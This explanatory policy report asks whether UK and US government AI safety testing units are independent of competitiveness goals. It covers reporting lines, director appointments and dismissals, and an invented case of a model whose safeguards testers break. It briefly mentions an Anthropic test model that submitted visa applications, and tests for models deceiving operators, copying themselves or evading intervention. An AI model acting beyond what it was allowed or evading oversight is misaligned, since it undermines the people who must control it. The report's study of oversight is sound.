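# Whether AI safety units inside the executive are independent of government competitiveness goals

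## The units and what independence means for them

An AI safety unit is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or behavior and advises on the results. The best-known examples are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and a center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The center opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. This report calls it "the US center" throughout. Both units belong to the executive branch, and the politicians above them also want their own country's AI companies to grow, attract investment and stay ahead of foreign rivals. These competitiveness goals give a government reasons to prefer some test results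 to others.

### What the units do and why governments founded them

A test begins when a company gives the unit access to a model. In both countries, companies do this voluntarily and may stop. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US center's May 2026 announcement of new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, describes the arrangement. Developers give government evaluators access to a model before its public release, and they frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. With the safeguards removed, testers can measure the model's capabilities, and they can also test the safeguarded version to measure how hard the refusals are to bypass.

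The testers then set the model tasks. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which founded the British unit, ministers listed four areas for early work. The testers would check whether a model could help malicious users, for instance with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could harm society, such as through manipulation or bias. They would also test the strength of safeguards and look for signs that people could lose control of a system, by checking whether it could deceive its operators, copy itself, or work around attempts to intervene.

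Afterwards the company hears the results and can fix the model. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers credit AISI with helping developers fix vulnerabilities before wide release. Officials hear the results too. In the US, specialists from several agencies may join an evaluation and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the center convenes. The units publish results less often. AISI published its first public analysis of trends across models, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, only after two years of testing, and some of the more than 40 evaluations that NIST had counted by May 2026 concern models that no company has released.

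Both units date from November 2023. The British one grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government had announced that April with £100 million. Ian Hogarth recalled in a progress report of the AI Safety Institute that the responsible department employed one AI researcher when he arrived as chair in June. Eleven months later the unit had more than 30 technical researchers. According to the founding paper, the unit was needed because companies were doing most of the testing of their own models, without a common standard, and no outsider, including governments, could verify the results. Another reason was that some tests need secret knowledge about weapons and attacks that only a state holds. Ministers summed up the mission as minimizing surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

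The American institute followed an executive order of the same year in which President Biden called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy development" of AI, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI says the institute's original purpose was to understand advanced AI and protect Americans from the threats it poses.

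Britain's Taskforce had three jobs: safety research, finding uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities. In November 2023 the government gave the research to the new institute and left the two promotional jobs with policy officials in the same department. In 2025 the United States instead put testing and promotion under one mandate, with one staff. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists tasks for the center that include evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It also makes the center the industry's main point of contact in the federal government.

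Neither unit is a regulator. A regulator can demand documents, forbid a sale or fine a firm that disobeys, whereas an evaluator measures and reports. The UK government stated in the founding paper that the institute would not determine regulation, would not declare any system safe and would carry no responsibility for release decisions. Even the paper's definition of an evaluation rules out a pass or a fail. In the US, as the AI policy publication Transformer reported in July 2026, in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. (The EU AI Office differs on this point, since it has legal powers.)

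The units' lack of power changes how ministers might interfere with them. A minister who wants to get round a regulator usually has to overturn a decision, which leaves a record. With an evaluator, it may be enough to delay a memo or soften an adjective. But ministers also have less reason to interfere with a finding that binds nobody, because it causes the government fewer problems.

### The goals of the same governments

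The main British statement of competitiveness goals is the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), which Matt Clifford wrote at the technology secretary's request. Clifford urged that the UK become "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and aim for "true national champions at critical layers of the AI stack". He also proposed that the government side with innovators in every part of the plan and ask whether each measure benefits people and organizations trying new things. The plan lists the AI Safety Institute among the UK's competitive strengths, alongside its startups and Google DeepMind's headquarters. Ministers later told Parliament that a new team would support "our national champions at the frontier of AI" with computing power, data and talent. *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, from the defense think tank RUSI, describes the plan as a move away from AI security and toward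 growth as the guiding principle of policy.

The American counterpart is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which opens, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its aims include having the most powerful AI systems in the world and getting allies to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. The plan links these two aims by stating that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits (reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). Its section on international diplomacy and security also includes evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, the most capable general models of the day.

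Both plans were still in force in 2026, with additions. In January, the "One Year On" edition of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that ministers had met 38 of the 50 commitments and set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to invest in British AI companies. It also reported that AISI had tested 30 frontier models. On 30 July, ten days after Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, the OECD's policy database entry, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), still listed the plan as the country's central AI strategy. By then Burnham had added a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce to promote growth and adoption, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). The latest statement of aims, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), came in October. Its package includes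 £120 million more for AISI and £60 million more for investing in British AI firms.

The House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing in January on carrying out the Action Plan. When the center announced its new company agreements in May, NIST said it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the plan and the commerce secretary's directives. In the American case, then, a competitiveness document directly affects the terms of testing. The changes of autumn 2026 left the plan in place. Executive Order 14434, of 29 September, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language and imposes no duties on companies, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits the same day. A White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, then had 120 days to recommend federal policy,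 according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

British ministers deny that AI safety and competitiveness conflict. They wrote in 2023 that safer AI would speed its adoption. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, DSIT's February 2025 announcement of AISI's new name, argued that the institute would raise public confidence and so drive uptake. The 2026 update calls safe AI "a precondition for growth". This is plausible over a decade, since a serious accident could set an industry back, but much less obviously true in a week when a safety finding would block or delay a launch.

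### Five questions about independence

Independence for these units covers at least five matters: who chooses what the unit tests, who controls the method, who controls the conclusion, who controls publication, and whether anyone must act on the result. A unit may be independent in some of these respects but not others, so the word "independent" alone is too coarse to describe it.

Control over what gets tested is the least visible kind, because a test that nobody runs produces no finding to suppress. A minister can leave a topic out of the mandate, or a company can decline to hand over a model. Control over how testing is done works through time and access. Competent, honest testers with three days and a model with all its safeguards will find less than the same people with three weeks and a model without them. Developers "frequently" give the US center versions without safeguards, which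 means they may not always do so.

Officials can influence the interpretation of a test result more easily than the result itself. The success rate of an attack is a recorded number, but whether that number is "severe" or "limited" is a judgment, which officials can dispute at length. They can also leave the judgment alone and influence how it is presented. When AISI's trends report appeared, the UK government added in its own press release that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks today, and that the capabilities in it could matter for "safety, security, innovation and growth". The caveat is fair for laboratory tests, but the mention of innovation and growth reflects the ministers' own interest.

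The founding paper commits the institute to sharing its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, companies and the public, but does not say who judges what is appropriate. Neither unit's results create a duty to act.

It also matters whom a unit is independent of. The British founding paper promises evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", meaning independent of companies, but makes no similar promise about ministers. Chris Fall, the center's director, praised "independent, rigorous measurement science" in the same announcement that tied the company agreements to the commerce secretary's directives, so he almost certainly did not mean independence from the secretary. Independence from companies is not enough if the government has adopted a company's success as its own aim. That company has less need to lobby, because someone in government already wants its launch to go well.

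Independence can be formal or de facto. Formal independence is protection in law or rules, such as a fixed term for the director, a separate budget or a duty to publish. De facto independence is how far a body in practice sets its work, reaches its findings and releases them without political direction. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* notes that the British government signaled in January 2025 that it would give AISI a statutory footing, meaning that Parliament would establish it and set its duties in law. In the US, Transformer reported in July 2026 that no statute set out the center's responsibilities, and that a bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would change this. A unit with no formal protection may still work undisturbed for years if its results happen to suit everyone, and outsiders could not distinguish this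 from independence.

### A counterfactual test

To apply these distinctions to a case, we can ask whether the unit's output would have differed if the government had had no commercial or strategic stake in the result. Output here includes the choice of tests, the finding, its wording, its timing and who receives it.

In an invented example, a British developer called Calder will release its most capable model next Monday. The state's investment fund owns part of Calder, and the prime minister is to speak at the launch. The real fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a new model developer, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Cabinet Office, AISI's home since the summer of 2026, helps govern the fund. In the example, AISI's testers find a week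 before the launch that a short series of prompts defeats Calder's safeguards in 18 of 20 attempts, after which the model gives usable help with an attack on hospital networks. They grade the finding as severe.

Suppose that in a second world the testers, the model and the 18 successes are the same, but there are no shares, no speech and no national interest in whether a British firm leads. In this world, the report goes to Calder and to ministers on Tuesday with the word "severe" in it. If the director in the first world changes the word to "moderate" after a call from a minister's office, the output differs and the unit fails the test. The unit also fails if nobody calls but a team leader who knows about the speech asks for ten more days of testing, to be certain, and the report arrives after the launch. It fails even though nobody ordered the delay and the extra testing looks like good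 science.

Suppose instead that the report reaches the minister unaltered on Tuesday and he lets the launch go ahead. His decision may be reckless, but the unit's judgment was not compromised, and the fault is that he has no duty to act on it. Some decisions about a report also have motives unrelated to competitiveness. AISI might keep the exact prompts secret because they would teach attackers, as it would for any company, with or without a stake. A minister might leak the report because he dislikes Calder's founder.

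A stake in competitiveness can inflate a finding as well as soften it. The US center's tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, and in that work a harsh result serves the competitiveness goal. A stake can also have benign effects. A government that hopes to build an industry on trust may pay for more testing than an indifferent one would, and might not have founded a unit at all without that hope. The test should therefore hold the unit and its resources constant and vary only the stake in the particular result. A difference counts against independence if it makes the finding less accurate, later, or available to fewer of the people who need it.

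Observers can rarely run this test, because only one of the two situations it compares ever happens, and most of the documents from that one are not public. Self-censorship may leave no written record at all. Observers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, which varies in strength. A draft that differs from the final text, with a record of who asked for the change, comes closest to direct proof. Testimony from former staff is useful, though they may have grievances. Timing can also suggest interference, for example when a new rule on publication follows an unwelcome finding within days. An organization chart shows only that someone had the opportunity to interfere.

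The British and American units often test the same models, but comparing their results can be misleading. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with three 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Political pressure on CAISI could explain the gap, but so could AISI's greater resources, since it has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The strongest evidence of a unit's independence is that it published, on time and in plain words, a finding that hurt a company its own government favors.

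### Closeness to power

People who want these units to succeed disagree about where to put them. One view is that an evaluator without legal powers has to rely on persuasion, so it should be close to the people who make decisions. Transformer's comparison gives this view some support. By its account, the US center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but played only a peripheral part in the administration's decisions on the most capable models of 2026. AISI appears to have more influence across its government, and its staff are better connected. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. American officials seem to have reached a similar conclusion. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October 2026 to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House,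 and an official there said trouble coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring them closer to decisions.

The best illustration so far comes from Britain, where the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November about the growing risks from advanced AI. Within days he had warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and called for international guardrails, as set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Few advisory bodies get such a response. Burnham himself also asked for the letter to be published, and it appeared on 30 November under his office's name.

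Critics of close ties between these units and government would argue that if the head of government decides when the public may read the testers' warnings, outsiders cannot tell whether a month without warnings means the testers found nothing or a report was suppressed, so even an honest all-clear loses its value. ControlAI wants Congress to make the US center an independent agency outside the Commerce Department, with authority to enforce safety standards on frontier developers. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the center to another department, reasoning that Commerce's mission of creating the conditions for economic growth could sometimes put it at odds with a safety body.

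Both camps want the testers to have influence, but they disagree about whether it should come from law or from access, which a prime minister or president can withdraw. The choice makes little visible difference while the findings are welcome, and Burnham clearly welcomed the letter of 29 November. A letter about Calder a week before the launch would be a harder test of the argument for relying on access.

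## Reporting lines to the head of government

AISI had been part of the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister, for only four months when its directors wrote to Andy Burnham in November 2026. Before that it had worked under a technology secretary, one step further from the prime minister. The officials and ministers above a unit matter because they usually approve its work plan, hear its results first and settle its disputes with the rest of government. If one of them is also responsible for growth in the AI industry, that person has a reason to dislike findings that hurt the industry.

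### The British line since 2023

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, although his team worked in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, it stayed in DSIT and reported to the prime minister through the technology secretary.

Well before AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, its parent department, DSIT, was also pursuing competitiveness goals. The Straits Times reported that DSIT set up AI Growth Zones, designated areas for data centers with their own approval processes and access to power. DSIT also oversaw the creation of the Sovereign AI Fund. By the first half of 2026, a single secretary of state was responsible for testing models, for attracting data centers and for the state's stakes in AI firms. If those duties had conflicted,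 that minister would have settled the matter inside the department, and outsiders might never have heard of it.

Burnham abolished DSIT on 20 July 2026, his first day in office. According to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published two days later, the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), which includes 10 Downing Street and the parts of the Cabinet Office that most directly serve him and his ministers. The OPMC contains a new AI Taskforce, whose job is to drive the government's AI strategy and unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". That statement of purpose mentions neither safety nor security. The new Taskforce has little in common with the 2023 Taskforce, which became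 AISI.

Ministers do not seem to have followed any rule about keeping security work separate from business promotion. The same changes that moved one security body closer to the prime minister also moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers for threats to national security, out of the Cabinet Office. It joined the enlarged business department, alongside the officials who help firms grow.

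The government has been clearer about the AI Taskforce's reporting line than about AISI's. According to Tech.eu, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the Taskforce, Lord Vallance chairs it, and it reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service. The same article gives no reporting line for AISI, only its new location in the OPMC, whereas the fact sheet gives that location as the Cabinet Office as a whole. Neither account puts AISI under the Taskforce. In September the government gave one person separate posts at AISI and as adviser to the Taskforce, which would make little sense if one body contained the other.

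Narayan is probably the minister responsible for the AI Security Institute (AISI), since he holds the AI brief in the Cabinet Office and speaks for the government when AISI's leadership changes. Romeo is at the top of the official chain either way. But AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed their letter of 29 November to Burnham himself. The AISI page announcing the letter still described the institute as part of DSIT, a department that ceased to exist in July.

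These documents show where AISI sits, but not whom it reports to. Most likely, AISI and the AI Taskforce both report to Narayan, and the directors can go directly to the prime minister when they want to. If so, the minister responsible for the tests also leads the growth strategy. Raconteur reported that he holds his post jointly in the business department and the Cabinet Office.

### One person in both jobs

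Until the end of September 2026, one official also worked on both testing and growth. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes both roles as full-time. As adviser, she supported work on the public sector, national security and economic growth. Under the July fact sheet, a prime ministerial adviser on AI was to support the AI Taskforce, so for about two months AISI's technical head was presumably also helping the body in charge of growth.

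In his tribute, Narayan credited her with building AISI into a world-leading institution, securing an AI deal between the UK and Ukraine, and establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. The zones need large companies to invest in them. One of the first big projects was a campus planned by OpenAI and the British cloud provider Nscale, but OpenAI pulled out earlier in 2026, citing regulation and energy costs. AISI also tests OpenAI's models. Someone responsible for both AISI and the growth zones could approve a harsh report on a company's model while trying to win back that company's investment. Nobody would need to pressure her to soften the report, because she would already know it might put the investment at risk.

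This is a conflict of roles, but it does not show that Leung ever softened a finding. OpenAI and Anthropic published AISI findings with their 2026 models while she held both posts, which is some evidence that she did not. That evidence is limited, because the companies chose what to print and outsiders cannot see a test that AISI never ran. Combining the posts also had a benefit, since the prime minister's adviser knew the tests at first hand and did not need another official to explain them.

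Leung gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The new posts separate the functions better than the old ones did, since she now advises the Taskforce on security and no longer runs AISI's technical work. In its announcement of 23 September, the government did not name her successor as the prime minister's adviser and said only that it would appoint one "in due course". The job has traditionally had a strong focus on growth. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, is a former government AI adviser. A successor with no post at AISI would remove the conflict of roles, but AISI would lose its best-placed ally in Downing Street.

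### The Super Intelligence Force

In the United States, the group closest to the president has an openly competitive purpose. Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its task is to organize the government's work on AI so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives come after that.

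Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter names three vice chairs, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office. None of these four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the US center. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Two people from outside government take part: former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar.

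Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in technology. In an interview quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he said Trump had insisted that the group ensure American primacy. "The risk of not being first is high," he added. He argued that coming second would increase the dangers, above all from adversaries, and that the country could deal with them better if it came first.

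Many national security officials would probably agree with Clayton, and he may be right about some threats. But if leading in AI is itself a safety measure, then a testing unit's finding that slows an American company counts as a danger as well as a warning. An official who plays down such a finding can sincerely believe he is protecting the public. This makes the counterfactual test hard to apply, because he could not easily separate the government's stake from his own judgment about safety.

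The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. According to the Hindustan Times, the report's topics include AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Under the charter, the group would also examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. The findings will go to Trump and Wiles.

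At the same meeting, the group commissioned a separate assessment of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The assessment covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological security and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael was assigned to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Both tasks are close to the US center's own work, but the group gave one to outside advisers and the other to the Pentagon.

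The group does more than promote the industry. That week its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, and their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But participants in the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment as a sign of sustained attention at the top. But he complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody knew whether the new role would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

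### The US center's informal line

Formally, the US center reports through NIST to the secretary of commerce. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described the center's growing ties to the White House, including a recent request that its officials also report informally to an office there. The article attributes this to two former government officials who knew of the continuing talks and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It does not name the office, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

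The claim rests on only two unnamed sources, but it fits with CNA's October article about a plan to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House. Together, the two articles make a shift toward the White House fairly likely, but we can't tell from them whether anyone there has altered, delayed or blocked a finding. The center had no permanent director at the time to object to an informal reporting line, which probably made one easier to set up.

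The effect of reporting to the White House depends on which office receives the reports. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the formal assignments of June 2026 spread AI security work over several parts of the White House. The national security adviser, Marco Rubio, reviews several documents before publication, including a joint AI security strategy. The vice president's office has no formal task, but it usually takes part in AI policy, and in April Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of large AI companies about the security of their models. If the center reports to a national security office, it is more likely to face pressure toward secrecy, whereas an office focused mainly on economic leadership has more reason to soften a finding about an American company. The choice of office also affects what outsiders can learn later, because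 the Freedom of Information Act covers the Commerce Department but not the president's immediate advisers.

An informal reporting line is also harder to examine than a formal one. When Burnham moved AISI, the Cabinet Office published a fact sheet, and journalists could ask about it the same week. A request that staff keep the White House informed need not produce a public document. Congress cannot easily question an arrangement that does not officially exist, and the secretary of commerce remains responsible for a unit that takes some of its direction from outside the department.

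The most recent public statement from the White House leaves the matter open. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), members of the Super Intelligence Force met on 3 December with the companies that had signed the White House accord and set dates for their internal controls. The White House said the officials and companies together "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct, and the news report does not identify who made it. But the Force, which is charged with keeping America in the lead, issued this reassurance about risk jointly with the companies concerned. Readers would have more reason to trust the assessment if the testers had published it themselves, with their evidence.

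### What a short line gives and costs

The best argument for a close reporting line is that warnings reach the head of government, as AISI's November letter did. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham formed his view of the danger from conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. On the Saturday before the letter came out, he phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed both on their own research findings. He asked companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and offered its expertise to other countries. AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. Few units inside an ordinary department could prompt this much action with a letter, although the phone calls also gave the companies a chance to be heard by the prime minister.

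Money is another possible gain. Some people quoted by the Associated Press argue that bringing the US center's staff closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, which would help a unit allocated $10 million a year. In Britain, AISI was promised an extra £120 million three months after its move. It is impossible to know how much the move contributed, since the same package also included money for British AI firms.

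The industry also favours closeness to the head of government. When Narayan got his seat in cabinet, Mark Boost, the chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the AI minister's "direct access to cabinet decisions". He said in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* that such a minister could break down barriers between departments and give British companies the backing they needed to stay competitive. He is probably right. But companies would use that access to ask for support, while AISI would use it to deliver warnings. The minister, who has already promised growth, would have to choose between the two if they concerned the same company at the same time.

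Critics of the American change are mostly worried about this kind of pressure. They fear that politics could influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that someone might change or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objects instead that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter, which needs discretion and secrecy, and that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights are overlooked. Toh could be right even if no official tried to protect a company's profits, since a president with no interest in the AI industry might also keep a dangerous result secret.

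A short reporting line also makes a unit's standing depend on one politician. Burnham had said little about AI when he took office, and AISI could not have known that he would become its most useful reader. A prime minister with other interests could have left the November letter unanswered. The reorganization also had drawbacks. Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random, and Clifford called the end of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste time. The Institute for Government, a research body, estimates that creating a new department costs at least £15 million at the start and much more in lost productivity. Downing Street answered that spreading DSIT's functions across government makes technology a direct engine of growth. This addresses the industry's complaint about lost momentum but not the position of the testers.

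Distance from the head of government protects a unit against a new leader only if that leader cannot easily remove whatever provides the distance. Burnham abolished the department between AISI and the prime minister in a single day, so AISI would not necessarily have been safer at a distance. The American group is no more secure. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, so the next president could end it as easily as Trump created it.

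Japan separates its AI testers from its top political body on AI. A 2025 law to promote AI created an AI headquarters in the cabinet, which the prime minister chairs and the other ministers belong to. The Japan AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency with its own management. Japan therefore has no equivalent of Narayan leading the growth strategy while answering for the tests. But the agency comes under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose main purpose is the success of Japanese business, so the separation is smaller than it looks. Japanese testers who find a problem in a domestic model are no further than British testers from the officials who want the model to sell, although they are further from the prime minister.

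## Appointments, dismissals and budgets

A testing unit may change its findings without being ordered to if the same people decide who leads it and how much money it gets. Its staff can work out which results might lose them a post or part of their budget. They can then practise anticipatory caution, avoiding those results through small choices that look like ordinary scientific care.

A director's worry about his job mainly affects choices that nobody checks, such as which model to test first, how many days to spend on it and how to describe the result. In the Calder example, the testers broke the safeguards in 18 of 20 attempts, and a director could hardly call that "moderate". With 11 successes, he could defend either "moderate" or "severe", and worry about his job might determine which he chose. Borderline findings are therefore the most exposed to this pressure and the hardest for outsiders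 to check.

An unexplained dismissal probably makes the remaining staff more cautious than an explained one. If a president says he removed a director for leaking, staff know not to leak, but if he gives no reason, they have to guess, and nervous ones will avoid anything that might have been the cause.

Direct evidence of this is scarce. The closest is in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, whose two sources, both former officials, asked for anonymity to protect the center's current employees from repercussions. They evidently believe that the staff could suffer for what others say about the center. But Washington officials often ask for anonymity, and the request does not show that anyone changed a test result.

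### The first American director

Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in early 2024 and left on 5 February 2025, 16 days after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Under her, the institute reached agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. Senior officials often leave when the presidency changes party, so her exit alone is weak evidence about the institute's independence.

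Two weeks later, the administration was planning to lay off federal employees on probation, a period that usually covers the first year in a job. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new, and Fortune (2025) warned that the layoffs might destroy it. The institute survived, and in June the Commerce Department gave it a new name and mandate. The episode shows that a new unit is more exposed to layoffs than an old one, because most of its employees have not yet earned the ordinary protections of government service.

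### Why Collin Burns lost the post

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to lead the center. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic. He was out within days, and accounts differ on who decided this, why, and whether he had started the job.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version. Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. This version implies that the department simply preferred another candidate. It also presents the event as a change of plan, which needs less explanation than a dismissal.

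The Washington Post reported instead that Burns was asked to resign. MeriTalk's summary of that report says the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also says the White House stepped in, four days into his tenure, and that the move was attributed partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". On this account, the White House removed Burns because of its feud with Anthropic.

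The second account is more likely, although the outlets that repeat it may all depend on the Post. That account explains the speed of the change, and the department's statement does not contradict its main point. Commerce could truthfully say it chose Fall even if the White House had first told it to drop Burns.

A more respectable possible motive is concern about a conflict of interest, because Burns would have overseen tests of models from a company he had just left. But the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, so the administration apparently had no general objection to people from the companies. None of the accounts gives this reason either.

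Competitiveness goals explain Burns's removal poorly. Anthropic is one of the leading American AI companies, and keeping its former staff out of government does not obviously help the country lead in AI. A president who disliked Anthropic would probably have removed Burns even if he had no interest in winning an AI race. Competitiveness goals would have played some part if officials disliked the company because they expected it to favor rules that would slow the industry, but this is speculation.

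Burns had no time to produce a finding, so a finding cannot have been the reason for his removal. The case could still affect later findings, because staff saw that their director could lose his post within four days and that a link to a disfavoured company might be enough. An evaluator who then found an Anthropic model safe had reason to wonder how the White House would react.

### Fall's resignation and the vacancy

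While Fall was director, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their offensive cyber capabilities, and lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported this correctly, the center's finding helped a company that was in a dispute with the center's own government.

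On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, mentions the export controls alongside the resignation but does not claim that one caused the other. A Commerce official gave a more routine explanation in Axios' *Scoop*, saying that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

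In April the department's spokesman said Fall would "serve as the next Director" and did not call the appointment temporary. Raman took his oath as NIST director on 30 June, 20 days before the news, so he must have started looking for Fall's successor almost at once. That would fit a temporary appointment, but also one in which Fall had already told his superiors that he wanted to leave.

In a letter of 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify both departures by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. The evidence that Fall was ousted is weak, because Khanna himself wrote earlier in the letter that Fall had resigned, and the Transformer article he cited describes only the removal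 of Burns. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, announced in October that Fall had joined its economic security and technology department as a vice president (CSIS, 2026).

Raman has been acting director since July. NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as head of NIST on 6 July. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but by early December, more than four months later, it had apparently not named one.

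As acting director, Raman can keep the tests running, and his seniority may even help the center. But he also runs all of NIST, so he now reports to himself. A separate director's only job would be to defend the center's work, and that person could appeal to the head of NIST if an official elsewhere in government wanted a conclusion changed. With Raman in both posts, there is one fewer stage at which someone could object.

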